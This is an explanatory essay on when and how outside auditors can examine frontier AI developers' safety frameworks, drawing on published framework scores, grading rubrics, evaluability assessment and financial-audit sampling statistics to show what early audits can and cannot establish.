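# When to audit a new AI safety framework

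## What is an AI safety framework, and what does an outside audit of one examine?

An AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models, such as a large cyberattack or help with making a biological weapon. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. In an outside audit, people who do not work for the developer examine the framework, or the developer's conduct under it, and report their findings to readers who could not check for themselves.

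Such an audit is hard to time. When a developer first publishes a framework, nobody has followed it yet, so an auditor can read the text but has no record to compare with it. A record takes months to build up, and in those months the developer releases new models and may well rewrite the framework. For example, METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Going by the dates there, only the first version stood for a full year, and the February 2026 version lasted about two months. Anthropic's models changed just as quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026, and that a successor, Fable 5, was released to the public in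 June.

A new version of a framework may change few of its commitments. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced commitments from one version of a framework to the next. When Anthropic moved to version 3.0 in February 2026, it weakened, strengthened, dropped or relocated 60 of the 69 commitments in the previous version. The next revision left 56 of 60 commitments unchanged. Zhu was the only human coder and relied on language models for much of the work, so the exact counts may be inaccurate, but a few coding errors could not explain the difference between the two revisions. Records from version 3.0 would therefore mostly still count under 3.1, while those from before February would mostly describe commitments that Anthropic no longer makes in the same form.

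### What a framework contains

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and finds nine recurring elements, though not every framework has all nine.

| Element | What the developer undertakes | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Name the abilities at which a model would pose severe risk | 9 |
| Model weight security | Protect the model's trained parameters from theft | 11 |
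| Deployment mitigations | Restrict access to dangerous abilities and block their misuse | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Hold a model back if safeguards are not ready | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | Stop building a model if safeguards are not ready | 8 |
| Full capability elicitation | Test in a way that does not understate what the model can do | 7 |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | Test at set points, for example before deployment | 9 |
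| Accountability | Set up internal and external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| Updating | Revise the policy from time to time by a stated procedure | 12 |

Most of these elements are connected. A developer starts with a threat model, which describes a plausible way a model's abilities could lead to catastrophe, and identifies the level of ability that would make this possible. It then tests its models for that ability. OpenAI's "High" biological threshold, for instance, is the point where a model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches this level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. Governance provisions specify who makes that decision.

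METR's counts show whether a framework includes an element, but not how strong that element is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, frameworks differ in how often developers test, how much margin they leave between a test result and a threshold, and how far they will go in response (some would delete a model's weights, while others would only pause development). An auditor therefore has no common checklist and has to work from the text of each developer's framework.

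METR proposed the idea of an AI safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write one, and four more joined them later. Twelve had published by METR's March 2025 edition, and Zhu still counted twelve in September 2026. In a December 2025 copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, six of the other signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had no framework. The remaining two were IBM and Samsung, whose documents METR treats as something other than frameworks. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud had no framework either.

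For some developers, having a safety framework is no longer voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" what the statute calls a frontier AI framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois. The Illinois duty begins in January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

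One side effect is that a company may now have two documents. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI released a Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the three state laws, on the day the Illinois House passed its bill, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. Before an auditor can check anything, someone has to settle which document, and which version of it, the developer is answerable to. Zhu estimates that developers' own accounts of their revisions fail to identify 64% of the material changes, and that three quarters of the changes to existing commitments weaken, remove or relocate them. An auditor who reads only the current version unknowingly accepts all of those changes as the starting point.

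### Design, implementation and operation

The word "audit" covers three different examinations. In a design review, the auditor asks whether the framework, if followed, would keep risk acceptably low. In an implementation check, the auditor asks whether the promised people, procedures and tools exist on a given date. In an operating audit, the auditor asks whether controls worked as promised over a stated time, called the operating period. A control is a specific, testable procedure or technical measure that carries out a commitment.

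Anthropic made the same distinctions in the security section of version 2.2 of its policy. It planned to audit the "design and implementation" of its security programme and expected this to include "a sampling-based audit of the operating effectiveness of the defined controls". Version 3.0 has no such passage. Zhu found a looser counterpart in the compliance framework, where Anthropic writes that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed.

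An invented commitment makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a developer writes: "We will evaluate every model for biological risk before release."

A design reviewer asks whether keeping this promise would make anyone safer. The wording leaves unclear whether "every model" includes a fine-tuned variant of an older one, and whether "release" includes letting thousands of employees use a model internally. It also doesn't require the developer to act on a bad result, so the developer could find that a model is dangerous and release it without breaking the promise. The reviewer also examines the test, because evaluators who spend an afternoon asking the model textbook questions may miss what a determined user could get out of it in a month. The reviewer can assess all this before the developer releases anything, using the text of the framework, the threat model behind it, the test protocol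 and the judgement of people who know biology and model testing.

In an implementation check, the auditor looks at what is in place at one point in time. This includes whether there is a team with the right expertise, a budget and a finished test set. The auditor also checks whether the release procedure has a step that blocks a launch until someone has signed the evaluation report, and whether that person knows about this requirement. Organisation charts and process documents provide some of this evidence, but a demonstration provides more. For example, the auditor can ask an engineer to try to push a dummy model through the release system without a signed report and see what happens.

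In an operating audit, the auditor first lists every model released during the operating period, preferably from public announcements and server records, because the evaluation team's own files would omit any model that skipped evaluation. For each model, the auditor looks for an evaluation report, compares its date with the launch date, and checks that the team tested the same version that customers got. A report dated two days after launch is a failure, even if its findings are reassuring. A release is a trigger event, this report's term for an event that makes a commitment apply. If the developer released nothing in the period, the auditor has nothing to test, because the developer has neither kept nor broken the commitment.

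A good result in one examination is only weak evidence of a good result in the others. The developer could test all six models on schedule but use a test too weak to detect a dangerous one. It could also have an excellent test and a well-staffed team, but approve one model without proper scrutiny because a competitor was about to launch.

### Compliance and adequacy

The fullest guide to outside examinations of this kind is Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. They separate two questions. In a compliance review, an outside party assesses whether a company follows its own framework, whatever the framework's quality. In an adequacy review, the question is whether the framework and the way the company implements it are good enough for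 the risks. (They prefer "review" to "audit" because audits usually concern legal duties and give a higher level of assurance. SB 53 has since blurred that line, because a Californian developer now has a legal duty to comply with a document it wrote itself.)

An old xAI criterion shows how much the answers on compliance and adequacy can differ. Until June 2026, as Zhu records, the company's framework allowed deployment if a model's dishonesty rate stayed below one in two on MASK, a test of honesty. Compliance was easy to check by running the test, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass, and it is hard to see how anyone could call that adequate. In the June revision, xAI replaced the number with a general commitment to apply acceptance criteria to each risk with a margin of security. The new standard may or may not be better, but compliance with it is much harder to check.

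Compliance and adequacy can each involve more than one of design, implementation and operation. Homewood and colleagues include implementation in adequacy, so a design review covers only part of it. A compliance review can rest on an implementation check, an operating audit or both. Readers need to know which, because "the company complies with its framework" might mean that a release gate exists or that the gate has worked through a year of launches.

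The difference appears even in the simple scoring sheet that Homewood and colleagues offer as an illustration. Its objective is for a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model is safe enough to deploy, to stay accurate after release. Five controls support this objective, and the reviewer marks each as implemented or not. Three could be in place on the first day: two designated monitors, an escalation protocol for the on-call engineer, and a system for sorting user feedback. The other two are a quarterly review of the threat model, which can't take place on schedule until a quarter has passed, and a check-in meeting after each release, which has to wait for a release. If the reviewer marks either of these as implemented on publication day, that can only mean the developer has scheduled it.

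### The evidence, and when it comes into being

Homewood and colleagues sort the evidence a reviewer might use into four kinds:

- Structural evidence concerns how the company intends to govern itself.
- Procedural evidence concerns how it turns those intentions into working procedures.
- Operational evidence concerns what staff do day to day.
- Technical evidence comes from the models and the systems around them.

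They rate each source for confidentiality and discuss how much assurance each kind gives. They do not sort the sources by date, although that is the distinction that matters for a new framework. Each of the four kinds includes sources from different dates.

| Kind | Can exist on publication day | Accumulates only with use |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The framework, organisation charts, signed statements by management, interviews with executives | Board minutes on decisions under the framework, past internal compliance reviews |
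| Procedural | Process documents, system documentation, interviews with the people who own each process | Approval emails, request tickets, internal reports on tests and incidents |
| Operational | Inquiries to outside partners about what the company has arranged with them | Staff accounts of daily practice, escalation threads, walkthroughs of real cases |
| Technical | Access to current models, the reviewer's own tests, details of model architecture | System logs, monitoring data and evaluation results produced under the framework |

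Operational evidence is the scarcest kind on the day a framework comes out, because the company has not yet operated under it. Much of the technical evidence already exists, although Homewood and colleagues rate most of it as highly confidential and companies may be slow to share it. A reviewer with enough access could attack a model's safeguards that day, but could not read six months of logs to see whether staff responded when the monitoring system raised an alarm.

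For the invented biological commitment, an auditor can inspect the test protocol, the team and the release gate at once, but signed and dated reports arrive one launch at a time. Even a long record is not necessarily honest. Homewood and colleagues warn that staff who expect a reviewer to read their messages may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that leave no trace.

Few developers start from nothing. A company that publishes its first framework may have been testing models for biological risk for years. Its old reports are worth an auditor's time because they show that the team can run the test and roughly how long it takes. They are weaker evidence that the company will keep a new promise to wait for test reports before launch, because no rule required it to wait when the old ones were written. An auditor cannot tell from them what managers will do when a report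 is late and the launch date is fixed.

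## What can an audit establish before a framework has been used?

On the day a framework comes out, an auditor can search the text for missing thresholds, undefined terms, decisions that nobody is responsible for, and promises the company could break without any outsider being able to show it. Frameworks from leading developers have contained all of these.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They checked each framework for a risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to impose on society. A complete tolerance gives a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. No company had a complete tolerance. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of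 deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but gave no probability, so a company could adopt the same definition whether it would accept a one-in-ten chance of such harm or only one in a million.

Comparing a framework with an earlier draft sometimes shows what is missing. xAI's draft framework had specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 dropped them. Grok 4, which xAI released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. Someone reading only the final version would find no threshold to compare with those results.

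Most of the twelve companies set thresholds in undefined phrases such as "meaningful uplift", so two evaluators could run the same test, get the same result and disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. Other wording lets a company leave a dangerous system running without breaking its commitments. xAI, for example, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks were "material and unjustifiable". Frameworks can also be vague about who is responsible. Google DeepMind named three internal councils in version 2.0 of its framework but replaced them in version 3.0 with an "appropriate governance function", so an auditor could not tell from the newer version who makes the decisions.

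A reviewer can look for such gaps systematically by using the categories from Zhu's study of revisions, which sorted commitments about model testing by whether they dealt with scope, triggers and thresholds, method, outside involvement, disclosure, or the action that a given result requires. If a framework has pages on method but nothing on required action, the company has promised to test but not to act on the results. The number of commitments is a poor guide, though, because Zhu's rules also count sentences with "may" or "consider".

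### A rubric for grading frameworks

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a more general way to judge a framework. The rubric has seven criteria, divided into 21 indicators. The first two concern the framework's effectiveness, the next three whether the company will adhere to it, and the last two whether outsiders can get assurance about either.

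| Criterion | Question in the rubric | Evidence a grader could have at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility | If the company followed the framework, would risk stay acceptable? | The text, the threat models, relevant research, expert opinion |
| Robustness | Does the framework allow for uncertainty? | Safety margins and overlapping safeguards in the text |
| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? | Staff, budget, the company's record on similar work |
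| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? | Named owners, incentives, plans for monitoring |
| Empowerment | Do the people who implement it have enough resources and autonomy? | Budgets, reporting lines, interviews |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? | The text |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine the framework? | Promises of review, any review of the draft |

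Graders give each criterion a mark from A to F. An A means further improvement would be marginal and the company's effort clearly matches the stakes. A C means the framework meets the core of the criterion but has notable weaknesses, and an F means almost every part needs work. On publication day, the compliance grade can only be a forecast based on what the company has arranged so far.

Alaga and colleagues advise against a single overall grade, pointing out that a framework with an F on credibility and robustness and an A on everything else would not deserve praise. If an A is worth five points and an F none, that framework would still average 3.6, between a C and a B. They suggest instead multiplying weighted scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance. Multiplication does penalise a very low score, since a zero for effectiveness makes the whole product zero. But the weights would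 not affect the ranking, because they multiply every framework's total by the same amount. To make effectiveness count for more, a grader would have to raise its score to a power.

They recommend that independent experts review a framework's effectiveness during the first drafting and again whenever the company updates it, and that third parties audit its implementation at regular intervals, for example once a year. Reviewing every update makes sense because a company can ruin a good design with one edit. Review during drafting also lets the company fix a problem before it has promised anything. But this schedule is demanding for a company that revises its framework often. The experts would have had to do five reviews in about five months by the time Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

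Alaga and colleagues expect the first version of any framework to be insufficient. Holden Karnofsky, a prominent advocate of such frameworks, has defended publishing them while they are still rough.

The rubric can be applied through a survey, a Delphi study or an audit. Outside experts can fill in a survey as soon as the framework's text is public. In a Delphi study, they also see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. An audit takes longer and depends on the company's cooperation, but the auditors can see confidential documents, interview staff and watch safety tests. That access matters most for grading feasibility, compliance and empowerment, because the published text contains little about them. All three methods rely on judgement, and few people know enough about AI safety to grade credibility well.

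### Scores for twelve companies

Stelling and colleagues used a finer measure than letter grades. They took 65 criteria from earlier work that adapts risk management to AI from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. They scored each framework on each criterion as 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%. A score of 0 means the company never mentions the matter, 50% means it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% means it meets the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the criteria on risk governance, another scored the rest, and two more checked the results for consistency.

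In the first edition, from December 2025, overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. In a 2026 revision, they range from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The criteria are divided into four equally weighted groups, so Anthropic's 34% is the average of its group scores of 26%, 21%, 41% and 49%. The revision also gives a "peer ceiling", the score of a hypothetical framework that combines the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve companies.

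| Group | What the criteria cover | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Known risks, the search for unknown ones, how harm could come about | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk tolerance, measurable thresholds for capabilities and safeguards | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Security, safeguards against misuse and loss of control, monitoring | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
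| Risk governance | Who decides, who can object, board oversight, audit | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The widest gap between the median and the ceiling is in governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies could copy board risk committees and internal audit from banking or aviation but mostly haven't. The ceiling for risk analysis is much lower, possibly because nobody yet knows how to set a sound risk tolerance for an AI model or measure a model against it. If so, a reviewer can reasonably ask a company to fix its governance provisions before publication, but sound risk tolerances and measurements may have to wait for more research.

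Some gaps are nearly universal. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk they had not already listed, and the other three scored at most 10%. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. No company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and none gave a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. No company scored above 50% on halting development when safeguards fall short.

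Small differences in the totals mean little. Meta's 21% and Google DeepMind's 20% are less than one point apart before rounding. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising Google DeepMind's score on two of them from 25% to 50% would close the gap. The researchers say the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Both editions cover frameworks as they stood in October 2025, including version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic has since reorganised that policy around a safety roadmap and periodic risk reports, with a section on external review of those reports. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers newer texts and describes the updated frameworks of five leading developers as fuller but with "weak teeth", because they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision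 authority. Its grades for safety frameworks ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral. So the newer frameworks still have some of the defects that SaferAI found in the older ones, although the two organisations use different criteria and their results are not directly comparable.

### Could anyone audit this commitment later?

Evaluators of social programmes faced a similar timing problem in the 1970s, when American agencies were wasting money on evaluating programmes too badly designed or run to have a realistic chance of working. In response, evaluators developed what *Evaluability assessment* describes as a planning exercise that costs little compared with a full evaluation. They clarify a programme's goals, work out how its activities should lead to them, find out what data exist, and advise whether to evaluate now or improve the programme first. *An Evaluability Assessment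 of the West Virginia Physical Activity Plan, 2015* credits a six-step version to Joseph Wholey, an American evaluation researcher, and presents the method as a remedy for a "rush to evaluate".

The practice is now routine in some places. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *CDC Program Evaluation Framework, 2024* tells evaluators to consider, before they start, whether conditions allow a useful and rigorous result. Evaluators can also do this while a programme is still being planned. *Evaluability assessment as a design tool for complex health interventions* describes how researchers on a European project about vaccine hesitancy used a checklist to improve their general plan before finalising it, then applied it to the proposals for seven regions. The checklist covered the logic of the design, the indicators and monitoring systems, and the money and staff.

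For a safety framework, this means asking whether each commitment has a clear goal, whether the activities behind it are in place, and whether anyone is collecting the data an auditor will need. The answers are very different for two commitments that Stelling and colleagues quote.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, committed to produce internal reports with detailed results of its capability evaluations "at least once every six months", and to share them with its Frontier AI Governance Board and its executive committee. This goal is clear enough to test because an auditor knows what document to look for, when it is due and who should receive it. To check the activities, the auditor can ask on the first day who writes the report, whether the tests are ready, and whether the board's four posts are filled, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk. Accountants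 do something similar in a SOC 2 Type 1 report, which covers a company's data controls as of a single date. For data, the auditor needs to know that the company will keep dated copies of the reports and minutes of the meetings that discuss them, so that an audit six months later can check whether the report was produced. The auditor can already see one weakness, which is that the quoted passage does not require the board to do anything after reading the report.

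Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The goal of this commitment is unclear because the passage does not specify what finding would make an update necessary or who would decide. The activities are also unclear, since version 3.0 has only this general phrase, whereas version 2.0 listed what the monitoring should draw on, including misuse incidents and continued testing. These two gaps lead to a data problem. If an auditor finds no updates after a year, the monitoring may have turned up nothing, staff may have ignored what it turned up, or nobody may have been monitoring. None of these would break the commitment, and the auditor may have no record showing which one happened.

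Google DeepMind could make this testable without giving up its discretion. It could name the person who decides, set a date for reviewing the monitoring results, and record every decision, including decisions to leave a safety case alone. An auditor could then check whether the reviews took place and whether the reasons given fit the evidence. There is strong reason to involve an auditor on publication day, before there is any conduct to audit, so that they can ask for this log from the start. A year later, nobody can reconstruct decisions that staff never wrote down.

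### Does a good score just reward good writing?

An audit done before a framework has been used cannot establish whether the company will follow it, however good the framework is. xAI had committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but according to Stelling and colleagues, it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results.

One objection to scoring documents is that a company could raise its score by writing a better document without changing its practices, and the results give this some support. Amazon had the highest score for security measures, 74%, after describing them over nearly three pages and naming its encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Amazon's security may well be better, but the scores can't show that, because nobody tested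 whether either company's model weights were hard to steal.

G42 ranked third in the study, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders may have something to learn from these companies, or that the smaller companies may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out.

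However, the scoring rewards specific wording, so "we will" scores higher than "we may". Under California's SB 53, a developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that promises a test every six months and skips one takes a legal risk that a company with vaguer wording avoids. A specific promise is therefore some evidence that the company means to keep it, at least where the law applies, but the same law gives cautious legal departments a reason to remove the specifics.

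A framework can also be specific and still be bad. A company could score well for defining its capability thresholds but set them too high to catch a dangerous model, or commit to outside audits but choose auditors who lack the expertise. Stelling and colleagues say their method cannot detect such flaws. The experts whom Alaga and colleagues would consult on credibility might detect them, because they judge whether the measures would work.

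The objection is therefore right that high scores do not show that a company is safe. Low scores are harder to dismiss. A company with a vague framework may be careful in private, but if the framework sets no threshold, no auditor can later check whether the company respected one. How well scores predict conduct is still unknown. Stelling and colleagues do not compare what companies promise with what they do, which they leave to future work.

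An auditor with access does not need to wait for that research. Amazon's three pages on security, for example, are effectively a list of things to inspect. In the first week, an auditor could check whether the encryption Amazon describes is running on the servers that hold its model weights.

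## How much operating experience does an audit need?

Rules about audit timing are usually stated in months; shipping inspectors, for instance, look for at least three months of records. For an operating audit of a safety framework, the number of times the company has used each control matters more, because the auditor tests those uses. Six months of operation could produce 180 daily reviews of an access log, two board updates, three pre-release evaluations, and no occasion to respond to a model that crosses a capability threshold. An auditor reporting then would have no evidence of how the threshold response works in practice, despite having plenty about the log reviews.

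An auditor can therefore begin by sorting the commitments by how often they apply.

| How often the control runs | Example | Uses in the first six months | Time to reach 29 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuously or daily | Daily review of who accessed the model weights | About 180 | One month |
| On a schedule | Quarterly update to the board | 2 | Just over 7 years |
| At each release | Evaluation for biological risk, with six releases a year | 3 | Nearly 5 years |
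| Rarely | Response to a crossed threshold, once a year on average | Probably none | About 29 years |

The last column uses 29 because an auditor needs that many uses without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 10%. G42 promises an internal report every six months, so reaching 29 reports would take fourteen and a half years.

The sorting depends on definitions. If "release" includes every small update to an existing model, a developer might have forty releases a year instead of six, but most of them would put little strain on the evaluation team. Crossing a threshold for the first time is rare, but if all the developer's later models are also above the threshold, the safeguards it requires apply to every release.

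A second disadvantage of rare controls is that staff get little practice at them. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, tells auditors in its Financial Audit Manual that the more often people apply a control, the more likely it is to be effective (GAO, 2026).

### What a clean record shows

The auditor first has to decide what counts as a failure. For the hypothetical promise about biological evaluations, a report signed after launch counts as a failure, but the auditor also needs a rule for missing paperwork. GAO tells auditors to count an item as a failure if they can't perform the planned test or a suitable alternative on it, so a company gains nothing by losing an unfavorable report.

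Suppose the control fails with probability p each time, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance that it works once is 1 − p, so the chance that it works n times in a row is (1 − p)^n. A control that fails half the time would still get through four uses without a failure about 6% of the time. To see which failure rates a clean record rules out, the auditor finds the rate at which such a record would turn up only one time in twenty:

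(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value of p is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. A control with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of n clean uses in a row. For large n, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is poor for short records (after four uses it gives 75% instead of the correct 53%) but good enough by 29 uses.

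| Clean uses in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time needed at six releases a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2 months |
| 2 | 78% | 4 months |
| 4 | 53% | 8 months |
| 6 | 39% | 1 year |
| 12 | 22% | 2 years |
| 29 | 10% | Nearly 5 years |
| 59 | 5% | Nearly 10 years |

After a year of perfect compliance, an auditor still cannot rule out that the release gate fails one time in three. To rule out a failure rate of 1%, the auditor would need 299 clean releases, which would take about fifty years.

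These limits are deliberately cautious, so they are higher than a sensible best guess. After n uses without a failure, someone who began by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would put the chance of a failure at the next use at 1/(n + 2). That is about 17% after four clean uses and 7% after twelve. Most auditors start with more information, since they have read the procedures and met the staff.

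GAO allows for such information by varying the confidence level. Its manual gives two sample sizes for checking that an agency's transactions comply with the law. Both are for an auditor who will tolerate a 5% failure rate and expects to find no failures. If the agency's controls look ineffective, the auditor may ask for 95% confidence and test at least 58 transactions. If they look effective, 80% confidence and 32 transactions are enough. The formula above gives almost the same numbers. For a 10% failure rate, lowering the confidence level from 95% to 80% cuts the requirement from 29 clean uses to 16. A developer with six releases a year would still need more than two and a half years to reach 16, so a favourable design review shortens the wait but doesn't make a first-year audit conclusive.

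The upper limit matters only to readers who want to know whether the developer's next model will have a signed report before launch. To establish what happened last year, when the developer released, say, six models, the auditor can check all six and say with near certainty whether each had one. (Government auditors take samples because they face thousands of transactions. GAO's tables assume more than 5,000.) The six reports are therefore much more useful to a regulator deciding whether the company broke a promise than to a government deciding whether to rely on the company's framework in future.

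### Why an early audit can find failure more easily than success

Auditors need much less evidence to conclude that a control does not work than to conclude that it does. *AS 2201*, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audits of American companies' controls over financial reporting, also generally requires less evidence for the first conclusion.

One failure is stronger evidence than one success because acceptable failure rates are low. If a control works on its first use, the auditor can rule out failure rates above 95% with 95% confidence, which is useless because nobody would accept a rate near that. If it fails on its first use, the auditor can rule out rates below 5% with the same confidence. GAO's auditors generally tolerate at most 5% when they test compliance, so one failure is enough to put the control in doubt. If the company promised to evaluate "every model",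 one failure also breaks that promise.

An early audit is more likely to find a failure if the control fails often. Suppose a developer has released three models in the first six months. A release gate that fails half the time would have an 88% chance of having failed at least once, compared with only 27% for a gate that fails one time in ten. An audit at six months is therefore a fairly good test for badly broken controls but a poor one for controls that mostly work.

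The auditor can learn more by looking at many controls together. If a framework has twenty controls and the company has used each one three times, the auditor has sixty uses to examine. If each control fails one time in ten, the chance of finding at least one failure is over 99%. If all sixty uses were clean, the average failure rate across the twenty controls would probably be below 5%, although one control could still be very bad. By auditing a whole framework early, the auditor can thus learn something about the company's general discipline well before being able to vouch for any particular control.

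Under the PCAOB's standard, a control can have occasional deviations and still count as effective, because no system gives absolute assurance. GAO tells auditors to look for the cause of a deviation, such as a change in key staff, a seasonal surge in work or human error. An evaluation report signed an hour late because the signatory was on a plane is a different finding from one that managers skipped to meet a launch date.

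Companies that fail early may ask for more time, hoping that later successes will dilute the failure. GAO's rules for financial controls guard against this. An auditor who expects no failures can test 45 items, but one who wants to allow for a single failure must plan to test 78 from the start. An auditor who finds a failure among the 45 cannot test 33 more and then apply the allowance for one failure. The equivalent for safety frameworks would be to set the operating period before it begins and not extend it once a failure is found.

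### Waiting for rare events, and running drills

Some of the most important commitments concern events that may not happen during the operating period. If an event occurs at random once a year on average, the chance that it happens at least once in t years is 1 − e^(−t), where e is about 2.718. That gives 39% in six months, 63% in twelve months and 95% in three years. An auditor who comes back after a year has a 37% chance of finding that nobody has had to use the control. The report should then list the control as untested, because a reader could easily mistake a blank entry for a pass. Even if the event did occur and the company handled it well, the auditor would have only one successful use, which leaves an upper limit of 95% on the control's failure rate.

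A company can use its framework more often by running drills. For example, an auditor could give the evaluation team a false result showing that a model has crossed the biological threshold, without warning the people who would have to respond. The auditor would then record how long the result took to reach a senior decision-maker, whether anyone suspended the release, and whether the engineers could restrict access to a model that was already running. The company could complete 29 drills in under two and a half years by running one a month, or in about seven months by running one a week. An engineer could test purely technical safeguards much faster, for example by repeating the dummy-model test of the release gate hundreds of times in an afternoon.

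Stopping the dummy model in a drill costs the company nothing, because no customer is waiting for it and no competitor is about to launch a rival. The drill can show that the alarm reaches the right person and that the off switch works, but not whether the chief executive would accept losing months of revenue to stop a real model.

It helps to assess each step of the response separately. Suppose drills have shown that the detection and escalation steps each fail less than 5% of the time, but executives have made the real decision to hold back a model only twice. The upper limit on the failure rate for that last step is 78%, so the limit for the whole response is at least 78%, however many drills the company runs on the other two steps. An auditor should count a successful drill only towards the steps it tested. A failed drill deserves more weight, because staff who cannot carry out a procedure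 in a drill are unlikely to manage it when a launch is at stake.

Drills also have to be unannounced and held at different times of year. GAO warns that watching people apply a control provides highly reliable evidence that they applied it properly on that occasion, but no evidence that they did at any other time.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The formula assumes that uses are independent, which is often false. Suppose a developer evaluates twelve models with only four versions of its test software. A bug in one version would spoil every evaluation that relied on it, so for that kind of failure the auditor has four independent uses and an upper limit of 53%, rather than the 22% the formula gives for twelve. The problem is extreme with fully automated controls. A million entries in an access log may all come from one configuration, and a flaw in that configuration would affect them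 all. PCAOB's standard treats automated controls as generally lower risk, provided that the company's general IT controls are effective. For an access restriction, this suggests testing the configuration thoroughly once and then checking who can change it, since each change would need a new test.

Failures can also cluster in particular conditions. Suppose one launch in five is rushed, and the release gate fails on half of the rushed launches but never on the others, for an overall failure rate of 10%. An auditor who reviewed six unrushed launches would find no failures and learn nothing about how the gate performs when a launch is rushed. The auditor would have to count only rushed launches to learn that.

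The best argument for counting months as well as uses is that a longer period is more likely to include a rushed launch, a departure from the evaluation team or a quarter in which computing power was short. Under the PCAOB's standard, testing a control over a longer period provides more evidence than testing it over a shorter one. Thirty evaluations spread over two years therefore provide more evidence than thirty in two weeks, even though the formula gives both the same limit.

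Controls also change. If a developer rewrites its evaluation procedure after the eighth of twelve releases, only the last four provide evidence about the current procedure, and the limit rises from 22% back to 53%. An auditor should therefore keep a separate count for each control. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 would have restarted many of these counts, while the next revision would have left most of them running. Financial auditors face the same problem when a client replaces a control during the year. Under the PCAOB's standard, they can base their opinion on the new control alone if it meets the same objectives and has been in effect for a "sufficient period" to test, which the standard does not define in months.

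The most serious difficulty is that auditors miss failures. A signed report might look perfect even though the evaluators tested the wrong version of the model or gave it too little time to show what it could do. If the auditor notices only half of the failures, the true upper limit on the failure rate is twice the calculated one, so twelve apparently clean uses would leave a limit of 44%. To rule out a 10% failure rate, the auditor would need 59 apparently clean uses instead of 29.

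The PCAOB's standard ranks tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff produces the least and is never enough alone. Watching staff work produces more, inspecting documents produces more still, and repeating the control oneself produces the most. For a model evaluation, repeating the control means running the evaluation again on the same version of the model and comparing the results. This is expensive, but an auditor could learn more from a few repeated evaluations than from a large stack of signed reports, because repeating them would reveal evaluations that staff completed on time but got wrong.

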